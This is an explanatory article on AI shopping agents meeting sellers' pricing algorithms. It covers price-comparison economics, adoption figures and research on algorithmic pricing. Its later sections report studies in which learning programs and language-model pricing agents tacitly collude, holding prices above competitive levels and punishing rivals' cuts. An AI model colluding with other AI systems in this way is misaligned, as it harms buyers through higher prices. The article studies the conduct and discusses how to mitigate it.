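# When Consumers' AI Buying Agents Meet Sellers' Dynamic Pricing Algorithms

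## What are buying agents and pricing algorithms, and how do they meet today?

Dynamic pricing means changing the price of the same product over time as demand, stock or rivals' prices shift. Airlines, hotels and ride-hailing firms have done this for years with pricing algorithms, which are programs that set or change a seller's prices based on data or rules. A buying agent is a program that compares offers, tracks prices or completes purchases for a consumer. Since 2025, the large AI companies have been building such agents into their assistants.

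Buying agents and pricing algorithms both respond to prices, so they end up responding to each other. Economists and computer scientists have studied such markets since the 1990s, mostly in theory and simulation. They ask whether buyers benefit, whether one side's software can take advantage of the other's, and whether many agents responding to the same price could move it in ways nobody intended.

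### The seller's side

In *Algorithmic Pricing*, Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024) define the practice as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices". They break it into input data (past sales, stock levels, competitors' prices, even the weather), rules that turn the data into a price, the resulting price, and a step in which the firm monitors the results and adjusts.

The simplest pricing programs follow competitors' prices. A merchant who sells phone chargers on Amazon can set the software to stay one cent below the cheapest competing offer and never go under $9. That rule needs no information about customers.

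Other programs estimate demand from sales. Spann and colleagues studied a company with 225 gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums, which used to change its prices only twice a year because printing new tags and deciding on new prices took so much labour. Electronic shelf labels and a consultancy's pricing software removed most of that work. The simplest software of this kind charges different prices and counts what sells. For example, a shop might sell 40 mugs a week at $12 and 55 at $10. Price responsiveness, the number of extra units buyers take when the price falls by $1, is then 7.5, and a straight line through the two points gives weekly sales of 130 − 7.5p at a price of p dollars. If each mug costs the shop $4, weekly profit is (p − 4)(130 − 7.5p), which is highest at a price of about $10.67. The program charges that price, counts the next week's sales and estimates again.

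Revenue management deals with stock that expires. Airlines run the best-known systems of this type, but hotels have the same problem. A hotel cannot sell tonight's empty room tomorrow, so it has to decide how many rooms to sell at each price before the night arrives. With 100 rooms, it might offer 70 at $130 to people who book early and hold back 30 at $180 for business travellers who book the day before. The method depends on guests differing in their willingness to pay, which is the highest price a buyer would accept. A guest who would have paid $180 and gets the room for $130 receives $50 of consumer surplus, which is willingness to pay minus the price paid. Spann and colleagues cite an estimate that UberX rides, whose fares rise and fall with demand, gave American riders $6.8 billion in consumer surplus in 2015.

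Personalised pricing, which is distinct from dynamic pricing, means charging people different prices based on data about them. A hotel that raises its rate for everyone as the weekend fills up is pricing dynamically, but it is personalising if it shows one visitor a higher rate because of that visitor's browsing history. A pricing algorithm can do either, both or neither. A bar's daily happy hour is neither, since the bar announces it in advance and doesn't adjust it to demand.

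### How much a consumer can hand over

A shopper can ask software only to compare products, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television with good reviews, and then decide and pay themselves. The software can also watch a price and send a message when it drops. The shopper still decides, but the alert determines when they consider buying. A price trigger goes further by instructing the software to buy as soon as the price falls to a stated level, much like a limit order on a stock exchange. With the most autonomy, the agent chooses and pays on its own, even for a request as loose as "a birthday present for my nephew, under $40".

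The big change for sellers is the price trigger. Software that only compares offers may shift a sale from one shop to another, but a person still has to be awake to click, and may change their mind first. A trigger fixes the buyer's response to a price in advance and delivers it immediately.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call an agent that makes the whole choice for its owner a proxy consumer. They point out that nobody can spell out all their preferences over a large range of goods, so the agent's choices will depart somewhat from what its owner wanted. In autumn 2026, the card company Visa tested 22 personal agents by having each make 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Many agents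 misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

### How purchases turn into the next price

Buying agents and pricing algorithms interact in a loop. A seller posts a price, and agents buy or wait. The pricing algorithm re-estimates demand from the resulting sales data, including the absence of purchases, and sets a new price, and the agents respond again. Human shoppers have always been part of such a loop, but agents change how quickly buyers respond, how long they can wait, and how similarly they behave.

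In the mug example, suppose that 20 of the 40 people who used to buy each week at $12 now leave the purchase to agents that wait for the price to fall to $10. In a week at $12, the shop sells 20 mugs. The next week it tries $10 and sells 75, the usual 55 plus 20 to agents still waiting from the week before. The program fits its line through those two weeks and estimates that each $1 cut in price sells 27.5 more mugs, nearly four times the underlying figure. It then calculates a best price of $8.36 and predicts 120 sales. Only about 67 mugs sell, because no backlog remains, and the week's profit is $294, compared with $333 at $10.67 before the agents arrived.

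A careful seller would want to separate agents' orders from everyone else's before re-estimating, but Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) found that only 23% of merchants could tell AI tools' traffic from human traffic.

Hadfield and Koh argue from economic theory that agents should bring real markets closer to the textbook competitive market by making it easier to search and check prices. Agents' errors do not distort market prices as long as each buyer is too small to move the price and the errors are independent and average out to zero, because one agent's overpayment then offsets another's missed bargain. If many agents lean the same way, for example towards one marketplace, the errors add up and prices stop reflecting what people want. This argument is theoretical, but it implies that whether agents err in the same direction matters more than how often each one errs.

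### Three outcomes that people fear

Discussions of this subject tend to run three worries together, and it helps to keep them apart because the evidence for each looks different.

In a feedback loop, each side's response strengthens the other's. In the mug shop, waiting agents caused a price cut. If their owners notice that waiting got them a lower price and reduce the agents' triggers to $8, the next round of waiting will cause a deeper cut, and so on. Such a loop can still stop, for instance when the price is so close to cost that the shop won't cut it further.

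Exploitation means that one side's software takes value because it can predict the other's. Suppose the shop was about to drop the mug to $9, but its software predicts that many agents will buy at $10. The shop charges $10 instead and keeps a dollar per mug that buyers would otherwise have saved. Buyers' agents can do the same if they work out that the shop always cuts its price after a slow day and delay their purchases to cause a slow day. The price may hardly move in either case.

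Instability means that prices or demand swing without settling. For example, agents might all buy at $10, and a pricing program might treat the rush as strong demand and raise the price to $12. Nobody buys for a week, the program cuts the price back to $10, and the agents rush in again. Each response counteracts the last one rather than reinforcing it, but overshoots. This can happen without anyone predicting anyone else's behavior, and quite possibly no one gains.

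A chart of prices is enough to show instability. Showing a feedback loop also requires evidence that each side's moves caused the other's, and showing exploitation requires an estimate of what buyers would have paid without the prediction. Feedback loops and exploitation are therefore much harder to identify in the records of a real market than in a simulation, where the experimenter can rerun the same market with one side's software changed.

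### How far the software has spread

Pricing algorithms have long been common among online sellers. Spann and colleagues cite a 2016 finding that about a third of Amazon sellers of best-selling products probably used them. They also cite a study of American rental housing, which found that landlords used such software to set rents for 34% of apartments as of 2019. Newer estimates are scarce.

Physical shops are now installing the equipment too. Walmart plans digital price tags for all its US stores, and Whole Foods also uses them, according to AsiaOne's *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026). So far the tags seem to have changed the labour of pricing more than the prices. Asa Farquhar of Relex Solutions, which sells retail technology, told reporters that shops usually update the tags on a fixed schedule, often weekly, and that price changes within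 the day remain very rare in groceries and general merchandise. Relex has an interest in calming shoppers, but researchers who followed a grocery chain after it installed the tags also found almost no surge pricing. About half of the US price changes that the data company Decodo tracked in 2025 were cuts.

It is unclear how many sellers personalise prices. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, denies that the company does. A staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found in January 2025 that firms selling tools able to tailor prices and promotions had at least 250 clients, but some of those clients may not use the tools to personalise prices. Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026 without a good count of the sellers that do.

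The buyer's side changed more in 2026. In September OpenAI announced "dots", personal assistant agents meant to rival Meta's Muse (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). In November it followed with Wallet, which connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets an agent pay within limits that the user sets. A spending limit is weaker than a price trigger because it caps what the agent may pay but doesn't determine when it should buy. ChatGPT users can buy from Target in a single checkout, and Walmart has a partnership with Google's Gemini. Amazon, however, blocks outside agents from its site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

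Consumers who have these tools don't necessarily trust them with money. Besides Visa's index and Wahba's article, the evidence includes a January 2026 survey of 322 US consumers by the research firm Gartner (2026) and results from the marketing company Omnisend, reported by Practical Ecommerce. The respondents and questions differed, so the exact gaps between the rows below mean little, but the direction is clear.

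| What the software may do | Share of people who accept it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Search for and compare products | 56% | Visa |
| Narrow the choice of household supplies | 31% | Gartner |
| Handle a transaction | 23% | Wahba |
| Decide a low-stakes purchase | 11% at most | Gartner |
| Complete a purchase, with the shopper "fully comfortable" | 8% | Practical Ecommerce |

PYMNTS's *Black Friday 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,387 US consumers on Black Friday (27 November 2026) and the next day, found that 57% of buyers had used AI for at least some purchases, up from 50% a year earlier. Among AI users, 33% had it compare options and 29% had it track prices. If those shares apply to the same buyers, roughly one in five Black Friday buyers used AI to compare options and one in six used it to track prices. AI users were more likely to say it had decided or strongly influenced where they bought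 (48%) than what they bought (40%), which suggests that assistants already have some influence on which seller gets the order.

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that on Cyber Monday, three days later, visits to US shopping sites through links from AI tools were up 91% from the year before and were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase. But AI assistants account for under 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain that Wahba cites.

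Very few shoppers let the software pay. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe, a payments company whose digital wallet connects assistants to customers' money, recorded $20 million in orders by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2025. Stripe processed $40 billion in total over those days, so the agents' share was about 0.05%. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents at about one order in 6,150. Stripe's figure misses agents that pay by other routes, but the agents' share would have to be twenty times larger to reach 1%.

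Stripe data reported in FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) show spending through agents reaching 115 times its 1 September level, a pace of more than $1 billion a year. Agents spent 95% more on Black Friday than on the Friday before, and 63% of that day's spending went to retail goods. In the quieter weeks of early and mid-November, the largest category was flights, travel and lodging, at over 40% of agent spending. Sellers in that category have the longest experience of changing prices by software.

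## What happens to prices when most buyers compare every seller?

Online booksellers and their customers were already using software to compare prices in the late 1990s. When a shopper looked up a book on Books.com, the shop's program checked the price at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders and charged slightly less than the cheapest of them. Shoppers could use DealPilot, a comparison site that listed some 50 offers for a book in about 20 seconds. In *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000) used it to search for a Harry Potter novel and found a copy for $8.47, while the three big stores charged $8.97 or $8.98.

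Greenwald and Kephart (1999), in *Shopbots and Pricebots*, modeled a market where most shoppers compare every seller and a few don't. In their model, prices never settle, and how far they fall depends heavily on the rule that the sellers' software follows. If every shopper compared every seller, a seller charging more than its cheapest rival would sell nothing, so we might expect prices to fall to cost.

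### A market with two kinds of buyer

Five sellers offer the same product. It costs each of them 0.50 to supply and is worth 1.00 to every buyer. A quarter of the buyers pick a seller at random and buy unless the price is above 1.00. The other three quarters use software that finds the lowest price, and they buy there. No buyer waits for a better price or prefers a particular seller.

Each of the five sellers gets at least 5% of all sales at any price up to 1.00, because the 25% of buyers who choose at random are split evenly among them. The cheapest seller also gets the 75% who compare prices. If no buyers compared, all five sellers would charge 1.00, which Greenwald and Kephart call tacit collusion, meaning prices above the competitive level without any agreement between sellers. If all buyers compared, the price would fall to 0.50.

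When some buyers compare every seller and others choose one at random, no fixed set of prices is stable. If all five sellers charge 0.80, each makes a fifth of the sales at a margin of 0.30, earning 0.06 per unit sold in the whole market. A seller that drops to 0.798 wins all the buyers who compare, makes 80% of the sales and earns 0.238. The others can undercut it in the same way, so prices fall. When the lowest price reaches 0.51, the seller charging it earns only 0.008. It could earn 0.025 by charging 1.00 to the 5% of buyers who find it at random, so it raises its price.

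The same reasoning rules out every other combination. Two sellers cannot both stay below 1.00. If their prices are equal, either one gains by cutting slightly, and if they differ, the higher-priced one sells only to random buyers and would earn more by charging them 1.00. The five sellers cannot all stay at 1.00 either, since any of them would gain by going to 0.998. That leaves one cheap seller and four at 1.00, but the cheap one can raise its price to just under 1.00 without losing any buyers, and its rivals will undercut it again. This holds as long as sellers can change prices in small enough steps.

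There is a lowest price worth charging. Write r for the share of buyers who pick at random, S for the number of sellers, c for the cost and v for the product's value. The cheapest seller, charging p, earns (p − c)(r/S + 1 − r). A seller that ignores the comparing buyers and charges v earns (v − c)r/S. The two are equal at

p* = c + r(v − c) / (r + (1 − r)S)

In the example this is 0.50 + 0.125/4, or 0.53125. Below that, a seller does better by going back to 1.00.

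### Three rules for setting the price

Greenwald and Kephart simulated this market with 1,000 buyers and five sellers over 100 million time steps. At each step, a randomly chosen buyer or seller acted, with sellers acting about once for every 10,000 purchases in the whole market. The researchers tested three pricing rules, and all the sellers used the same one each time.

The game-theoretic rule picks a price at random, so that rivals can't predict it and slip underneath. The odds have to be such that every price between the floor and 1.00 earns the same on average. The chance that a seller charges less than p is then

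F(p) = 1 − [r(v − p) / ((1 − r)S(p − c))]^(1/(S − 1))

This puts most prices either close to the floor or close to 1.00. Each seller should earn 0.025, which is what it would get from its random buyers at full price, and the simulated sellers earned about 0.0255. The formula implies that a random buyer pays 0.77 on average and a comparing buyer pays 0.58.

A seller using short-sighted undercutting uses the same information about buyers and also sees rivals' current prices. It picks the price that would earn the most if no rival changed price, which is always either 1.00 or one step (0.002) below some rival. This produces price-war cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step and then jump back to a high price. Once the lowest price is within a step of 0.53125, the next seller to act returns to 1.00 and others follow. The last seller still at a low price then raises it from 0.53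 to 0.998, which keeps all the comparing buyers, and the next seller to act undercuts it. Average profit was 0.0515 per seller.

A seller can set prices by trial and error without any information about buyers or rivals. It moves its price by a random amount between 0.01 and 0.02 and keeps going in the same direction until its profit falls, then reverses. The prices of sellers using this rule drifted up to nearly 1.00 and stayed there, earning each seller 0.0841. The most each could have earned, with all five charging 1.00, was 0.10.

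Price wars started among the trial-and-error sellers but died out. A seller that cut its price without getting below its rival lost margin and gained no customers, so it raised its price again, and the rival soon found that it could raise its price too. In a longer version of the paper, Greenwald and Kephart add that when two sellers take turns undercutting each other, each ends a round with about the same share of buyers as before but a lower price, so cutting prices looks like a mistake.

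Every buyer in this market buys one unit, so the sellers' profits also give the average price paid.

| Pricing rule | What the seller must know | Profit per seller | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic | Buyer mix, number of rivals | 0.0255 | 0.63 |
| Short-sighted undercutting | Buyer mix, rivals' current prices | 0.0515 | 0.76 |
| Trial and error | Its own profit | 0.0841 | 0.92 |
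| All five at full price (ceiling) | | 0.10 | 1.00 |

In each row, three quarters of buyers compare all five sellers, but the amount buyers pay above cost differs more than threefold between the game-theoretic rule and trial and error.

### From 75% to 95%

Suppose now that buying agents spread until 95% of buyers compare every price. The formulas for the game-theoretic and undercutting rules give the following.

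| | 75% compare | 95% compare |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price worth charging | 0.531 | 0.505 |
| Game-theoretic rule: profit per seller | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Game-theoretic rule: average price paid | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| Undercutting: profit per seller | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| Undercutting: average price paid | 0.766 | 0.753 |

Under the game-theoretic rule, more comparison cuts sellers' profit by four fifths, and even random buyers gain, paying about 0.68 on average instead of 0.77. Under short-sighted undercutting, more comparison has almost no effect. The price falls at a steady rate from 1.00 to the floor, so the average is halfway between them and each seller's profit is (1/S)[(v + p*)/2 − c]. More comparison lowers only the floor, which was already close to cost. The top of the cycle stays at 1.00 because the 5% of buyers who remain random are enough to make it worthwhile for a seller to abandon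 the price war when the price reaches the floor.

More comparison means lower prices if sellers already price as game theory recommends. Greenwald and Kephart thought this assumption unrealistic, since real sellers know neither the mix of buyers nor their rivals' plans. For sellers that set prices by trial and error, there is no formula, only the simulation at 75%.

The model has one gap that matters for today's agents: no buyer in it waits for a lower price. Agents set to buy only at 0.55 or below would sit out the expensive part of every cycle, and sellers would lose most of the sales that make the cycle profitable. The 1999 simulations don't show whether the cycle would continue under those conditions.

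Faster repricing doesn't help buyers much either. In the longer version of the paper, Greenwald and Kephart let one of five undercutting sellers change its price five times as often as the rest. The fast seller earned 0.1111 and each slow one 0.0351, because the fast seller undercut its rivals far more often than they undercut it. Together the five earned 0.25 per unit sold, about what they had earned at equal speeds, so the fast seller's gain came from the other sellers. That gain gives every seller a reason to reprice faster, and the researchers foresaw an arms race in which shops would overload comparison sites with automated price checks and the sites would start charging for them.

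### When sellers use different rules

Sellers do well when they all set prices by trial and error, but that may not last. Kephart and colleagues tested one seller using one pricing rule against four using another. They also changed the market, so these numbers aren't comparable with those above. A quarter of buyers checked one price, a quarter checked two and half checked all five. Buyers' valuations were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the product cost nothing to make. The maximum profit was 0.05 per seller.

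| | Profit of the lone seller | Profit of each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| All five use trial and error | 0.0387 | 0.0387 |
| One undercutter, four trial-and-error sellers | 0.0690 | 0.0225 |
| One trial-and-error seller, four undercutters | 0.0136 | 0.0361 |
| All five undercut | 0.0337 | 0.0337 |

When one of five trial-and-error sellers switches to undercutting, it nearly doubles its profit at the expense of the other four. Those four then have the same reason to switch, and the last to hold out earns a profit of 0.0136. Once all five have switched, each earns less than at the start. Kephart and colleagues compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Buyers benefit only slightly, because the undercutters' cycles of price wars still leave prices well above the game-theoretic level. Undercutting also requires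 detailed knowledge of buyers that a real shop would struggle to get, so some shops may have to keep using trial and error.

Sellers can do better than short-sighted undercutting by thinking one move ahead. In *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in agent economies*, Tesauro and Kephart (2000) found that even a very small amount of lookahead in the pricing rule reduced the endless price wars. Kephart and colleagues show how a seller can look ahead with Q-learning, in which a program learns by repetition how much profit each price brings in over time, giving later profits less weight.

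Against a single short-sighted undercutter, this learning seller followed the price war down to 0.196 and then dropped straight to 0.037. The undercutter's best response was to jump back up to 0.50, the price a monopolist would charge, and the learner then priced just below it. By skipping the cheapest stretch of the war, the learner raised its average profit from 0.0892 to 0.1089. The undercutter's profit also rose, to 0.1076. When two such learners competed, the war ended almost immediately and the price never fell below 0.44. Together they earned 97% of what a monopolist would have made.

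Buyers get their bargains in the low-price part of the cycle, so lookahead hurts them. The effect of lookahead also suggests that the 1999 results for undercutting, if anything, understate prices, at least with two sellers. Kephart and colleagues could not run the method with more than two sellers because the table of prices that the program had to learn became too large.

Modern repricing tools are mostly simpler than this. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, built a dashboard like the ones that Amazon merchants use. A seller uses it to set a starting price, a pricing rule for when it holds the Buy Box (the slot where the marketplace shows only the cheapest offer) and another for when it has lost it. Each participant in an experiment designed an algorithm this way, which then competed with another participant's for 50 rounds.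 In each round, one buyer bought one unit at the lower price, so every buyer in this market compared sellers.

Prices don't necessarily fall to the bottom of the permitted range, as textbook theory predicts, because the sellers' algorithms react to each other. An analysis of every pairing of 67,068 distinct algorithms found that any price in the range, from 2 to 10, could hold, because a seller gains nothing by undercutting a rival whose algorithm will respond with its own cut. Prices could also cycle endlessly. Among human participants, prices rose when the dashboard warned about price wars, as commercial tools do, and rose most when it offered a ready-made rule of copying the rival's price. When language models replaced the human sellers, those that reason step by step before answering reached higher prices than the humans had, while the others undercut each other and ended up with low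 prices.

### Buyers who choose how much to search

In all these markets, each buyer either always compares prices or never does. In *Shopbot Economics*, Kephart and Greenwald instead let buyers choose how many prices to look up when each lookup has a cost. Such a market can cycle even without a price war. When many buyers compare, prices cluster near the floor, so an extra quote saves little and some buyers stop comparing. Prices then spread out, and quotes become worth paying for again.

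In one run that Kephart and colleagues describe, at each step half a percent of buyers reconsidered how many prices to check, and the mix of buyers cycled every 15 steps instead of settling. The swings tended to grow when more buyers reconsidered at once. The cycle depends on the first quote taking much more effort to get than later ones, as when most of the effort is in opening the comparison site. If every quote takes the same effort, the market settles with buyers looking at one price or two.

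Buying agents could remove this brake by making an extra quote almost free, but whoever runs the agent might not pass on the saving. Kephart and colleagues also considered a comparison service that has a monopoly on price information and charges buyers for each quote. The service earns the most by pricing the second quote so low that nearly everyone buys two. Sellers then have to charge little more than cost, but the service takes almost the whole value of the product in fees, so buyers are no better off.

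### What if the agent also checks whether the product suits?

Besides reading prices, an AI agent can ask a caterer whether a menu works for a guest with an allergy, or look up whether a dishwasher fits the plumbing. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) model this kind of search in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*. Buyers arrive one at a time and see the posted prices and what earlier buyers found. They check the most promising sellers first, at a small search cost each time, and buy from the first whose product passes. Some faults show up only after the sale. A seller with unlucky early results may lose all later buyers, because none thinks it worth checking.

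When sellers in this model choose their own prices, the result is much like that of Greenwald and Kephart's 1999 model. With two or more sellers of the same type, no single price is stable, so sellers again randomise their prices. Each earns what it would earn as the only seller, multiplied by the chance that none of its rivals suits the buyer. A buyer suited by only one seller is similar to the random buyers in the 1999 model, but is tied to that seller by taste rather than by unwillingness to compare prices.

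Prices can rise when checking sellers costs buyers less. In the clearest case, a single seller's product suits half of all buyers, and each check costs 0.10. Buyers need two checks per purchase on average, so search adds 0.20 to the price of 0.30. If an agent makes checking free, the seller raises the price to 0.50. Buyers still pay 0.50 in total, and the seller keeps the whole saving. Lucier and colleagues prove that with sellers of the same type, the price never rises by more than the saving, so buyers are never worse off. When several sellers compete, buyers can keep some of the saving. Cheaper checks also keep more sellers from dropping out, which lowers prices.

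Better-informed checking is riskier for buyers. Lucier and colleagues give an example with two sellers, free checks and no production cost. In terms of dishwashers, almost every product on offer is a dishwasher, half of those fit the buyer's kitchen, and three quarters of those that fit clean well. At first the software can confirm only that a product is a dishwasher. Both machines look equally good, so the buyer takes the cheaper one and competition drives the price almost to zero. But the buyer gets a dishwasher that fits and cleans well only three times in eight.

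If the software also checks whether each machine fits the buyer's kitchen, a quarter of buyers find that both do, and the sellers still compete for them on price. Half find that only one fits, and its seller faces no competition for them. Prices rise to as much as 0.75. Purchases create 50% more value than before, 0.591 per buyer instead of 0.394, because far fewer machines are useless. But sellers take 0.375 per buyer, and consumer surplus falls from 0.394 to 0.216.

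This proof shows that better search can hurt buyers, but not how often it does. Its simple numbers make the effect large, and with ten sellers instead of two, a buyer would rarely be left with only one that fits. The reassuring result about easier checks is narrower, since it holds only if every seller still being considered is of the same type. The model also assumes that agents serve their owners faithfully and that everyone reports honestly on what they bought.

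### A shortlist or a purchase

Some AI assistants suggest a few products and leave the choice to the shopper, while some agents choose for the shopper. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, compare how each affects prices. Their market has three products, A, B and C, from best to worst, and buyers who differ in how much they will pay for quality. A marketplace lists two of the products, and the third is sold elsewhere, where shoppers without AI don't look. People comparing two products give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs more in proportion. Without AI, price differs more, so shoppers give it too much weight.

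The AI in the model sees all three products and knows exactly how much each buyer cares about quality. An assistant shows the buyer the two products that suit them best, and the buyer compares those with the usual bias. An agent picks the product that suits them best, and the buyer only approves it. Each seller charges everyone the same price and knows which kind of AI buyers are using.

Suppose three software products cost nothing to copy and are worth $200, $180 and $100 to the buyer who values them most. Suppose also that shoppers give quality half its proper weight, the strongest bias the model allows. Guo and colleagues' formulas then give these prices.

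| | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, marketplace lists A and B | $6.45 | $2.90 | not seen |
| No AI, marketplace lists A and C | $28.57 | not seen | $7.14 |
| Buying agent, either listing | $12.59 | $5.18 | $1.44 |

If shoppers used to see only A and C, the agent cuts both prices by more than half, but if they used to see only A and B, it roughly doubles A's price. Shoppers who focused on price barely noticed that A was slightly better than B, so the two sellers had to compete hard on price. The agent gives A's quality full weight, which lets A charge more. Adding C pushes prices down, but C is too weak a substitute to offset this. Without the shoppers' bias toward price, A and B would have charged $12.90 and $5.81, and the agent would have lowered both slightly. With the bias, average consumer surplus falls from about $93.50 to $88.90, even though every buyer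 now gets the best product for them at the going prices.

With an assistant, prices rise for a different reason. B now appears next to A for buyers who care a lot about quality and next to C for buyers who care less. To win the second group, B's seller would have to cut the price that the first group also pays. If the shoppers' bias is strong enough, and depending on how B compares with A and C, B's seller earns more by keeping its price up and leaving the second group to C. A's seller then faces less price competition, and where the marketplace lists A and B, both prices end up higher than without AI. If B's seller competes for both groups instead, both prices fall.

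An assistant can also leave an individual shopper worse off even as prices fall. Someone who used to buy A from a page showing A and C may now see A and B, with A still ranked first and cheaper than before. Next to B, A's extra quality looks expensive, so the shopper switches to B and loses more in quality than they save. An agent would have bought A. Both results assume the AI identifies people's tastes perfectly, which many of the agents in Visa's test did not do.

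## Do buying agents break up high prices held by pricing algorithms?

In Greenwald and Kephart's simulations, sellers that set prices by trial and error drifted up to high prices more or less by accident. Pricing algorithms can also keep prices high because each has learned that a price cut is unprofitable once rivals respond. Buying agents send more buyers to the cheapest seller, which makes a price cut more rewarding but also makes the price war that follows more costly.

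If Greenwald and Kephart's five sellers all charge the full price of 1.00, and three quarters of buyers compare prices, each seller earns 0.10 per unit sold in the market. A seller that drops its price to just under 1.00 earns 0.40 until the others respond. If they respond with a price war under the game-theoretic rule, each seller earns 0.025 a round until the war ends. The seller that cut its price gains 0.30 once and loses 0.075 in each round of the war, so it ends up worse off if the war lasts more than four rounds. A pricing program that gives enough weight to later profits will therefore stay at 1.00, even without any agreement between sellers.

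### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could learn this by themselves. It used two Q-learning programs, like those in Kephart and colleagues' tests. Each program sold one product, with a unit cost of 1, to buyers who differed in which product they preferred. It chose among 15 prices and stored only the previous round's prices. It had no information about demand and could not communicate with its rival. It chose prices at random at first, and over time settled on whatever had earned the most.

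Sellers that thought only about the current round would charge about 1.47 in this market, and a single owner of both products would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between those two points:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the sellers' gain was between 70% and 90%, where 0% means full competition and 100% means they earn as much as a monopolist.

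High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have learned badly. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54 in the next round, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3–4%, and cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a rival's cut, priced close to the competitive level, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits.

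The profit gain fell from 85% to 64% with three sellers and to 56% with four. The programs also learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 rounds to settle at mid-range settings, or 97 years for a shop that reprices hourly. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a seller could hardly let such a program learn from scratch on real customers.

### Petrol stations and Amazon sellers

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines the software's effect on margins. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), give the main figures in an article of the same name.

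Stations don't announce which software they use, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly, within four weeks, in at least two of four respects: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, and the reactions to crude oil prices and to local weather. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017. Stations that choose to adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software.

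Adoption raised margins by about 15%. Margins rose much more at stations with local competitors than at those without, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just forecasting demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where every station had adopted than where none had. Stations in those markets also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a rise.

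This looks much like the punishment in the simulations, but the researchers had to infer who used the software, and they couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If they did, the shared supplier might have coordinated prices. Germany also requires stations to publish their prices, which helps drivers find cheap petrol but lets every rival's software detect a cut immediately.

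The economist Leon Musolff observed that Amazon sellers adjust their prices at different times and that the design of repricing tools may help them coordinate on higher prices. Hillenbrand and colleagues therefore had the sellers in their experiment take turns. Prices in the experiment rose mainly because participants started higher and chose more lenient rules. Once a match was under way, prices stayed roughly flat on average.

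### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training that Q-learning does. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that when Fish and colleagues let language models set prices in repeated markets, the prices also ended up above the competitive level, even when the researchers changed the wording of the instructions.

The competing sellers in those experiments were nearly identical. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sellers that differed. Their sellers ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and received their own prices, sales and profits but not the demand formula. The researchers made a seller patient or short-sighted by instructing it to maximise profit over a long or a short horizon.

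| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Most differences between sellers brought prices down, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller delayed agreement, but prices ended up higher. With five sellers, lasting high prices never appeared.

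*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) reaches a similar result in theory. It models sellers with identical products and no costs, whose pricing programs hold the price anywhere up to 1. One seller, earning no more than the median profit, then switches to a simple learning rule that does about as well over time as the best fixed price would have. The paper proves that with N sellers, the average market price can then be at most (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.52 with five and 0.33 with ten. The switch lowers the price because every buyer in the model chooses the cheapest offer. But if the other programs can tell which seller has switched and adapt to it, the price can stay high however many sellers there are.

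*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues for regulation but also presents the main objection to this research, that the experiments are too simple to predict what would happen in markets with many sellers or fast-changing conditions. The result for five sellers partly supports that objection, but the German results make the risk harder to dismiss in markets with two or three sellers.

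### When every buyer goes to the cheapest seller

Some of these experiments show what happens if every buyer has a perfect comparison agent. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), two sellers offered identical products, and the cheaper one took all the demand. Conventional learning programs mostly competed the price down, and after ten million rounds, prices were close to cost in 25 of 28 pairings.

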